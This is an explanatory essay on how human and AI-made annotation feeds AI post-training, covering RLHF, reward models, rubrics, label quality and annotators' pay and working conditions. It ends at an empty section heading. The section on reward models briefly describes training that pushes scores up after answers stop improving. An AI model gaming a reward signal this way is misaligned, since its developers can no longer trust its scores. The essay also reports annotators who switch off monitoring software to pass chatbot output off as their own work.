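# Low-paid annotators, AI-made labels and the quality of AI training data

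## How human feedback is made and what the charge against it is

Human feedback is material that people write or judge so that an AI model can learn from it. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and at that stage it continues a text more readily than it answers a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training. For the first chatbots,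 only people could supply the judgements that post-training needed, and people still supply many of them.

An annotator is someone who writes, rates, compares or checks such material for pay. Many annotators work through data vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit them and sell what they produce to AI developers. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

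Critics of this trade complain that it treats annotators badly and that some annotators now let a chatbot do the work. Both could be true without the data being any worse. To work out whether either problem makes models worse, we need to know how annotators' judgements get into a model.

### One task, from order to delivery

A task begins when a developer wants its model to improve at something but lacks the data. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book annotators weeks ahead.

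*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes the work from the annotator's side. It is the Chinese news site 凤凰网's translation of *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were already working. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model the work was for or what the project was meant to achieve. An annotator in that position has only the written instructions to go by when a case is unclear.

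Some tasks are shorter. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. In one guide, the desired style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

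The vendor sends finished work to the developer in batches, usually weekly. Lambert describes an example contract of about $500,000 that runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer tries the data, tells the vendor what is wrong with it, and expects to discard a larger share of it than of later batches. The data should visibly improve the model by week four or five, but sometimes it never does. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

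### Demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics

Annotators make three main products, and a prompt printed by Lambert can illustrate all of them. In it, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance and mysterious origins.

A **demonstration** is an answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate. Here the annotator would choose the five artefacts and write the descriptions. Vendors also call this a "golden output". Some projects also require the reasoning behind the answer. 凤凰网 describes annotators who had to write out each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model could later follow the same steps.

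To make a **preference label**, an annotator compares two answers generated by a model and records which is better. Suppose answer A reads well but wrongly takes two of its five artefacts from Egypt, while answer B gets the cultures right in flat prose. The annotator has to decide which fault matters more. The criterion can be very broad. In the data that *Value Imprint* (2024) examined, annotators chose the more "helpful and harmless" response. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert mentions an early project with an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, although the developer reduced each score to a win or loss for training.

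According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice. They don't show whether the annotator thought for ten minutes or ten seconds, or whether the choice came from a chatbot. The chosen answer isn't necessarily correct either, because both answers may be wrong and the annotator still picks the less bad one.

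A **rubric** is a written list of criteria for grading answers to a task. Lambert's rubric for the museum request has ten items. Naming exactly five distinct artefacts is a "hard rule", and so is choosing each from a different culture and period. Clear organisation is a "principle", which ranks lower. Under this rubric, the choice between A and B is no longer a matter of taste, because A breaks a hard rule.

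Some annotators write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others apply them to a chatbot's answers. 凤凰网 reports that clients sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their model still fails, so the annotator must first find a request that the model fails. Mercor calls such a request a "stumper". One annotator tried to find one by asking models to build dashboards for managing stock.

### How the labels shape a model

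The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, set the pattern, and Lambert gives its rough quantities. The developer first trains the model to reproduce about 10,000 demonstrations, which teaches it to answer questions in the expected form. The developer then uses preference labels on answers to about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

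A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number for an answer where it used to put out text. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between them into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the reward model scores A and B equally, it predicts a 50% chance that the annotator will choose A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which moves its scores towards whatever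 the annotators chose, for good reasons or bad. The formula has no term for who made the choice or how carefully. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out, it also assumes one stable preference behind all the labels, and so treats disagreement between annotators as noise.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No annotator has to read these answers, because the reward model's scores replace human judgments. The scores are an imperfect substitute, and if training optimizes for them too strongly, they keep rising after the answers stop improving. Developers therefore commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point.

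Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, skips the reward model and uses the pairs to train the language model directly to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Both methods use the same labels, including any mistakes in them.

### The move to rubrics and checkable tasks

By 2026 this recipe is only one part of post-training. According to the report that 凤凰网 translated, a worry spread through the industry from about early 2025 that training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and prints what it should, so a model can learn by trial and error without anyone's opinion.

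Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the check as either an exact match with a known answer or a unit test, which is a small program that tests another program. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Lambert and colleagues named the method in 2024 with Tülu 3, where it was a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts after training on roughly a million preference pairs. It soon became central to models that reason at length before they answer, and reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models.

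Few kinds of work come with such a test. No program can tell whether a financial analysis is good, for example. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write down what makes work in their fields good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows how the two methods fit together. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and an answer earns reward according to the ones it meets, so a task with an answer key can be treated as having a rubric with a single criterion. If "exactly five artefacts" and "five different cultures" carry five points each and clear organisation carries one, the answer with two Egyptian pieces gets six points out of eleven.

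Rubrics help even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which rubrics penalised bad mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong check would have missed. It also cites a project that trained models on expert-written rubrics for complex instructions, and the gains carried over to tests the models had not seen.

One annotator's judgement can affect more of a model's training through a rubric than through a preference label, which compares only two particular answers. A rubric can grade every attempt a model makes at a task, and in this style of training a model may go over the same tasks hundreds of times.

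People still do some of the older work, but their share has shrunk. According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Preference labels come from both people and models, and leading developers still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. Models also write many rubrics, and in training they normally apply even the ones experts wrote.

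### Two ways of outsourcing to AI

"Outsourcing to AI" can therefore mean two different things. One is undisclosed model use, where an annotator has an AI model do work that the buyer believes a person did. A retail specialist at Mercor, described in the report on 凤凰网, had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer, opened Copilot and ChatGPT and asked them how to change her prompt so that they would fail at it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. All the data vendors strictly forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. Their employees describe filtering out machine-made material as a constant battle.

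The other meaning is AI feedback, in which a developer openly uses labels from a model instead of from people. This is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a model's label at under a cent. The developer also chooses the model, writes its instructions and knows which labels came from it, so it can compare them with human labels and drop them if they do harm. When annotators use a model without disclosing it, the developer pays the human price and doesn't know which model they used, what instructions they gave it or which labels came from it.

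We can infer little from a developer's success with a model it picked and tested about an unknown chatbot whose output arrives mixed in with human work, even if the two produce identical labels. Harm from this hidden use also would not show that the developer's open use is a mistake.

### The charge in six premises

The charge against the industry is that bad working conditions and hidden AI use spoil the data and the models trained on it. The full argument depends on six premises.

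1. AI companies and data vendors pay for much annotation badly and organise it badly.
2. Bad pay and organisation make annotators less careful.
3. The same conditions lead annotators to pass work to AI models.
4. Labels from models serve the purpose worse than the human labels they replace. The comparison is with what the same annotator would otherwise have delivered, perhaps in a hurry, and an ideal expert's label is the wrong yardstick.
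5. The checks that vendors and developers run do not remove the damage.
6. What remains makes the trained model worse.

This list contains two routes to bad training data. In the first, tired or hurried people make mistakes, the mistakes get past the checks, and the model learns from them. That could happen even if no annotator ever used a chatbot. In the second, annotators use chatbots without disclosing it, which makes the data worse only if the chatbot's labels are worse than the ones they replaced. Poor pay also may not be why annotators use chatbots. Well-paid annotators save time with them too, and if that is the main reason, higher pay would leave much of the problem unsolved.

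## What data quality means when the label is an opinion

Most of the six premises are claims that something makes labels worse, so testing them requires some idea of what a good label is. A label for an arithmetic problem is easy to judge, because anyone can compare it with the correct answer. A preference label is harder to judge, because two careful people can disagree about which of two answers is better without either making a mistake. Someone who complains of "bad data" may have any of five properties in mind.

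| Property | Meaning | What a buyer needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The label matches a known correct answer | An answer key |
| Consistency | One annotator gives the same item the same label at different times | Repeated items |
| Agreement | Different annotators give the same item the same label | Several labels per item |
| Variety | The labels cover the range of views among the people whose views the buyer wants | A suitable mix of annotators, and repeated items to tell views from noise |
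| Authenticity | The label is the judgement of the person credited with it | Knowledge of how the annotator produced it |

### How the properties come apart

Annotation teams rely most on agreement between annotators. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the ten calculated agreement, including several who doubted that it showed the labels were right. Agreement is easy to calculate, and teams can't check every label against an answer key, because if they had one they wouldn't need annotators. But annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. If the museum curator's request for artefacts from "different periods" means different eras, but every annotator takes it to mean different centuries, they would agree perfectly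 on the wrong labels.

Consistency doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which stock phrases recurred weeks or months apart. The annotator gave the repeated words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. According to the paper, a second person might still have labelled them differently. An annotator can also be consistent in one half of a task but not the other. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments' functions differently.

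Few teams check whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported such a check. When the interviewers raised the idea, one researcher replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Without repeated labels, a buyer can't easily tell whether annotators disagree because they hold different opinions or because they are guessing. If 100 annotators split evenly on whether an answer is offensive, perhaps 50 always say yes and 50 always say no, or perhaps all 100 are guessing. Two annotators picked at random agree about half the time either way, so a measure of agreement can't distinguish the two cases. Repeating the question can, because annotators with settled views will all give the same answer again, while only about half of the guessers will.

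Annotators disagree both because they make mistakes and because they judge differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, with pure error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those cases. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between annotators, such as how strict they were. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found this even for a task that researchers had considered objective.

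Some of these differences follow from who the annotators are. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful), using their own values. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27%. A varied pool of annotators does change the labels, but it is hard to predict from someone's background how they will rate a particular request.

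Authenticity is the only one of the five that leaves no trace in the label itself. Harvey and colleagues still count the annotator's identity as a separate source of bad data, alongside error, unclear instructions, items with too little information and subjectivity. Their example is a label from an AI model in a task meant to collect human preferences. Authenticity also comes in degrees. If an annotator reads a chatbot's suggestion, thinks it over and accepts it, the answer may be only partly their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites evidence that people analysing text anchor on a model's suggestions.

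### What the annotator is for

The properties that matter depend on why the developer asks people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

Under **extension**, annotators stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every case, and should answer as the developer would. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way. They wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A label is bad if the developer would overrule it, even when the annotator was sincere and every other annotator agreed.

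In the **evidence** account, annotators know something the developer doesn't. This may be a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. A bad label is then a false one, and the developer should look for annotators with medical knowledge. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. If 30% do, their answers are not mistakes, and a developer who keeps only the majority label discards the information it wanted. Coyne's example of this account is Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

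Under **authority**, annotators have some right to decide how the model behaves, like a small legislature. Coyne applies this to whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election has a factual answer, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether chatbots may refuse to give it. On this view, a label is bad if it comes from somebody with no standing to decide, and a good label can't be overruled by checking it against an answer key. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no such standing. Annotators would have it only if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions.

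The choice also affects which checks make sense. Gold questions, tasks with a known answer, can help find annotators who misunderstand the developer's policy or get facts wrong. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, using these questions removes people for holding unpopular views. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, and he finds minor cases of it in well-known projects. Anthropic, for instance, wanted its annotators' independent judgement but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack. He finds a different problem in InstructGPT's instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take "helpful" to mean helpful by OpenAI's standards, by the public's or by their own. If annotators use different standards, their labels will disagree even though everyone has followed the instructions.

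Coyne proposes splitting annotation into parts, such as style, factual accuracy and offensiveness, and collecting each under the account that suits it. He acknowledges that this leaves the developer to decide how much each part should count.

Most of the commercial work described in the previous section seems to be extension or expert evidence. Contractors who follow OpenAI's style guide extend the company's judgement, and professionals who write rubrics give evidence. In both cases, the developer needs a label that matches its policy or is true, and a person's own judgement is valuable only as a means to that. This weakens the assumption that a chatbot's label must be bad, though the assumption is much safer where developers want to know what people prefer.

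### When there is no settled opinion to report

All three accounts assume that the annotator has a judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onward that found people answer questions on which they have no opinion, sometimes only to be cooperative. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

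They looked for both in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which some annotators had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases where an annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator had scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the change. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Most of the rest looked like confusion about the task. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The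 classification also depends on their own view of what a person could plausibly care about.

The 150 requests in PluriHarms contain no exact repeats, so the team compared each annotator's ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

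The paper's best-known result uses a looser measure. For each annotator, the team took all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings varied as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. The half of annotators with lower values rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The team then simulated small projects by drawing five annotators at a time and recording whether most rated a request above 50. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

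That figure probably overstates the effect of filtering. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and another 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add the two, since 28 of 150 is just under 19%.

The measure is also open to doubt. Li and colleagues deliberately built PluriHarms from requests at many levels of harm. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will give widely spread ratings within that theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who condemns every privacy request will look consistent. The result shows that the choice of which annotators to keep can push the labels in one direction, here towards stricter verdicts, but not that the stricter verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues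 leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested consistency more directly. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases twice in every session. They analysed answers from the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These participants earned $12 an hour. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify how they decided over the sessions, while others varied without a clear pattern.

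Attentive people on reasonable pay still contradict themselves, and a label isn't bad merely because the same person might have given another. Someone may change their mind after thinking harder, and the later answer could be the better one. A weak preference will also produce mixed answers. If a person picks A over B three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent that as a lead of about 1.1 points for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object to treating answers the same way when the person has no preference or when the wording of the question decides the answer.

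Two annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still measure different things. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Four test cases

An annotator hired to check whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine might paste the question into another chatbot and submit its verdict. If the verdict is correct, the label is accurate but not authentic. That is enough if the developer only wanted to know whether the dose was right, but the developer now wrongly believes that a human has checked the machine's answer. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, a majority vote among them may just repeat that chatbot's mistakes. The annotator has also broken the agreement, whether or not the data is worse as a result.

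If the task was to say which of two answers the annotator prefers, the copied label can't be "correct" in the same sense. It may match the annotator's own preference, but only by luck. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers were divided along similar lines in a survey of 155 people, mostly in language technology. Of the 120 who said when paid participants could acceptably use models, 10 accepted it for factual or other non-subjective tasks. Another 14 said it was never acceptable, often arguing that a researcher who is content with a model's output has no reason to hire people.

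An annotator working under a short time limit may read two answers quickly and sincerely pick the one that seems better. This label is authentic, but it may be wrong. If one answer contains a false claim that the annotator had no time to check, the label is poor evidence of which answer is accurate. But a quick reaction may be exactly what a developer needs to learn which answer appeals to users at a glance. Speed alone is a poor sign of a bad label. Keswani and colleagues found that slower responses were associated with less stable choices, even after they allowed for how difficult each person found the case. Their participants had no tight deadline, however, so this doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

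Software that translates or corrects an annotator's writing raises a different problem, because it changes the wording but may leave the annotator's judgement intact. Of the 120 researchers in the survey, 22 accepted help with editing or grammar and six accepted it as support for non-native speakers. Such help seems reasonable for a nurse who knows what a good care plan contains but writes awkward English. A developer buying a rubric wants the nurse's knowledge, and clearer sentences make the rubric easier to use.

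The software may change more than the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models essays that people had written in 2021, along with expert feedback, and told the models to make only grammar edits. The edits still changed the meaning significantly. An annotator who uses such a tool should therefore reread the result, and the developer should keep the original. If the developer is buying demonstrations for their natural human prose, even an edit that preserves the meaning removes part of what it paid for.

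The last case compares a factual check with a moral judgement. For the medicine dose, accuracy comes first, and a developer can use any reliable source. The choice between two kidney patients has no reference answer. A chatbot could give a sensible and consistent answer, but that wouldn't tell a hospital how its patients or the public would choose. The hospital needs authentic answers from a suitable range of people, and must expect some to conflict. Many real tasks mix the two kinds of question. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers about abortion law has to check the statutes and judge whether the tone is fair, then record both judgements in a single click.

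### Fitness for purpose

In all these cases, a label is good to the extent that it gives the developer the information they bought it for. Velutharambath and colleagues reach a similar view about academic research, arguing that the harm from using models depends on the aim of the study.

Outsiders have difficulty applying the standard because developers seldom publish what a batch of labels was for. Katya and her colleagues at Mercor didn't know either. Researchers usually have to use substitutes, such as accuracy on questions with an answer key or agreement with experts. Those work well for the medicine dose, but researchers who use them for opinions can count a legitimate difference of view as a mistake.

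## What annotators are paid and how their work is organised

Annotators' pay is easier to find out than the quality of their labels. The first premise of the charge is that AI companies and data vendors pay poorly for much annotation and organise it badly. Published rates run from under $2 to $400 an hour, so the claim about pay is true of only some annotators.

### Pay from the lowest tier to the highest

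The best-known pay figure comes from Kenya and is several years old. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, a San Francisco data vendor with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama's annotators labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) reported that these annotators took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. This figure is better documented than most in the field because TIME saw payslips and internal documents and interviewed four employees.

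Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* gives OpenAI's contract rate with its vendor as $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the annotators took home. Some of the difference presumably went on managers, offices and tax, but a developer that pays a vendor more can't assume that much of the extra money will reach the annotators.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and conditions there later improved somewhat. Fairwork, an Oxford project that scores employers, at first gave the company no points. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies and practices, which raised its score to 5 out of 10 in 2023. A follow-up two years later (Fairwork, 2025) still found gaps in areas such as living wages and job security, and Sama introduced or promised further changes, including salary increases. The promised changes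 may now have little effect, because *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company was winding down.

Very low pay has continued since that contract. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, still describes Kenyan annotators as underpaid. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Her hourly pay depends on how long each task takes. At one task a minute she would make $3 to $15 an hour, and at one every five minutes, 60 cents to $3.

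American annotators who rate Google's AI products earn several times the Kenyan wage. Many of them work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian report of September 2025, which Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. They said pay started at $16 an hour for "generalist raters" and $21 for "super raters". Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, gives similar figures and adds that super raters do the same kind of work but usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. People hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds as much as their colleagues, because the agencies kept a share.

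Professionals who write rubrics and demonstrations can earn much more. The fullest account of their work is *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report by The Verge and New York Magazine whose English text also circulates as *你可能會是下個目標*. It opens with Katya, the former journalist on Mercor's rubric project, who had answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs paying from $45 an hour. In October 2025, Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier listed work for experts in biology, Malay or Spanish-language coding at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described rates of $150 or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) puts the usual offer to specialised professionals at $100 or more.

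Headline offers like these are a poor guide to what most experts could get. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the vendors' public job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Pay for the same profession could vary widely between vendors.

| Field | Lowest vendor median, per hour | Highest vendor median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
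| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Pay varies partly because vendors recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 at one vendor to $300 at another. Vendors don't have to fill jobs at the advertised rate or offer many hours of work at it.

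### What is left after unpaid hours

An hourly rate covers only the hours that a vendor pays for. Annotators also train, take qualification tests and wait for tasks, often for nothing. To find out what an hour of their time really earns:

effective hourly pay = hourly rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025) describes John, a British annotator who started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Averaged over all 48 hours, he earned about $11.25 an hour, which was below the legal minimum.

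The main US figures on unpaid time come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups tested their questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025. They received 160 responses from people at 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and interviewed 15 of the respondents.

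The 137 people whose figures the organisers used earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, and someone who waits eight earns $11.76. Both are below the $13.75 that one respondent in Missouri gave as the state's minimum wage at the time.

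Just over half of respondents said they were also not paid for qualification tests, and a quarter said they were not paid for training. Among independent contractors, 56% said they were not paid for training. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage.

These percentages are not a reliable estimate for US annotators as a whole, because people with a grievance are more likely to fill in a union's survey and the union has an interest in the results. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. The report is careless in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% on one page and 19% on another. Still, its wage figures agree with those Bansal and Fraizer collected. The calculation above is also unaffected by how common unpaid waiting is, because it depends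 only on the number of hours a person waits.

Professionals also spend unpaid hours looking or waiting for work, although their pay rates are higher. Katya applied for dozens of jobs on Mercor and similar platforms and got three. Mimi, a screenwriter in the same report, was told for five weeks that a project was about to start. For people in her position, the number of paid hours in a month matters more than the rate.

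### Time limits

GlobalLogic's annotators have a time limit for each task. One annotator Bansal interviewed had 30 minutes per task when she started and 15 about six months later. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each, sometimes longer. If a task had two 500-word answers, reading them once at 250 words a minute would take four minutes and leave 11 to check every claim and choose a rating. She said the shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work.

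Of the union's respondents, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of them thought the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Some annotators who run out of time reportedly hurry, skip the task or carry on unpaid.

Some supervisors asked annotators to hurry. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024, heard at first that quality came before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic annotator and a member of the union, said managers had told annotators to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something, so they could finish in five minutes.

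More than 60% of annotators with time targets at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the time was too short, and a third did so every week. This may protect the accuracy of individual labels. But if annotators skip the long and difficult tasks, someone else has to do them under the same time limit, or the developer gets fewer of them completed.

Annotators who exceed a task's time limit may lose pay. A Telus annotator described having five minutes to check a long video. If the check took ten, Telus would pay for only five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus annotators reported, that works out to $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task expired once it passed its maximum time, and the annotator earned nothing for it. One Outlier annotator had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid nothing if it took longer.

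Mercor tracks time with software called Insightful, which records what people do on their computers and flags minutes without typing. Companies say they need it to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Chris, one of its workers, had seen colleagues disappear from a project after admitting that they had gone over the target time, so he switched the software off while he read instructions and kept working for free once the time was up. The extra time may have improved his labels, but Mercor would have recorded him as finishing within the limit, and a manager who relied on those records could conclude that the limit was reasonable or could be shortened.

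### Unclear standards and unfamiliar subjects

Jackson-Artis once had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was no expert. She imagined a patient in a car, searching for the information she was editing. Another GlobalLogic annotator, a super rater, had recently been given answers on astrophysics and mathematics to check, although he knew neither field. He said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle.

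Google's contractors used to be able to skip tasks outside their expertise. In December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites, Google told those working on Gemini to rate the parts they understood instead, and to add a note saying that they lacked expertise. This is defensible if the note stays with the rating and someone uses it. If the developer keeps only the score, it can't tell an expert's rating from a guess.

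The union's report gives a headline figure of 87% for respondents who "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". The detailed answers are milder. About 46% said this happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said at least once a month.

Hiring qualified people doesn't help if the vendor then ignores their qualifications. One annotator with a PhD told the union that the employer had looked for biology experts, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. A business specialist at Outlier had an answer marked down by someone with no background in business. Appeals took effort, so managers advised people to raise their average by producing more good work instead of appealing.

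Most of the union's respondents were also unsure how their employers judged them. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. A GlobalLogic annotator in Texas described almost no training, a 97% accuracy target, and guidance documents that didn't cover many of the answers people had to rate. At Mercor, Chris once asked for guidance on Slack and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". He said annotators could lose their jobs if they judged wrongly.

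GlobalLogic's way of settling disagreements may do more direct damage. It gives the same task to several annotators, and if their ratings differ, they meet to agree on one. One participant said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the outcome. After the meeting, the annotators' ratings match regardless of who was right, and no longer show that they disagreed.

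### Secrecy and sudden endings

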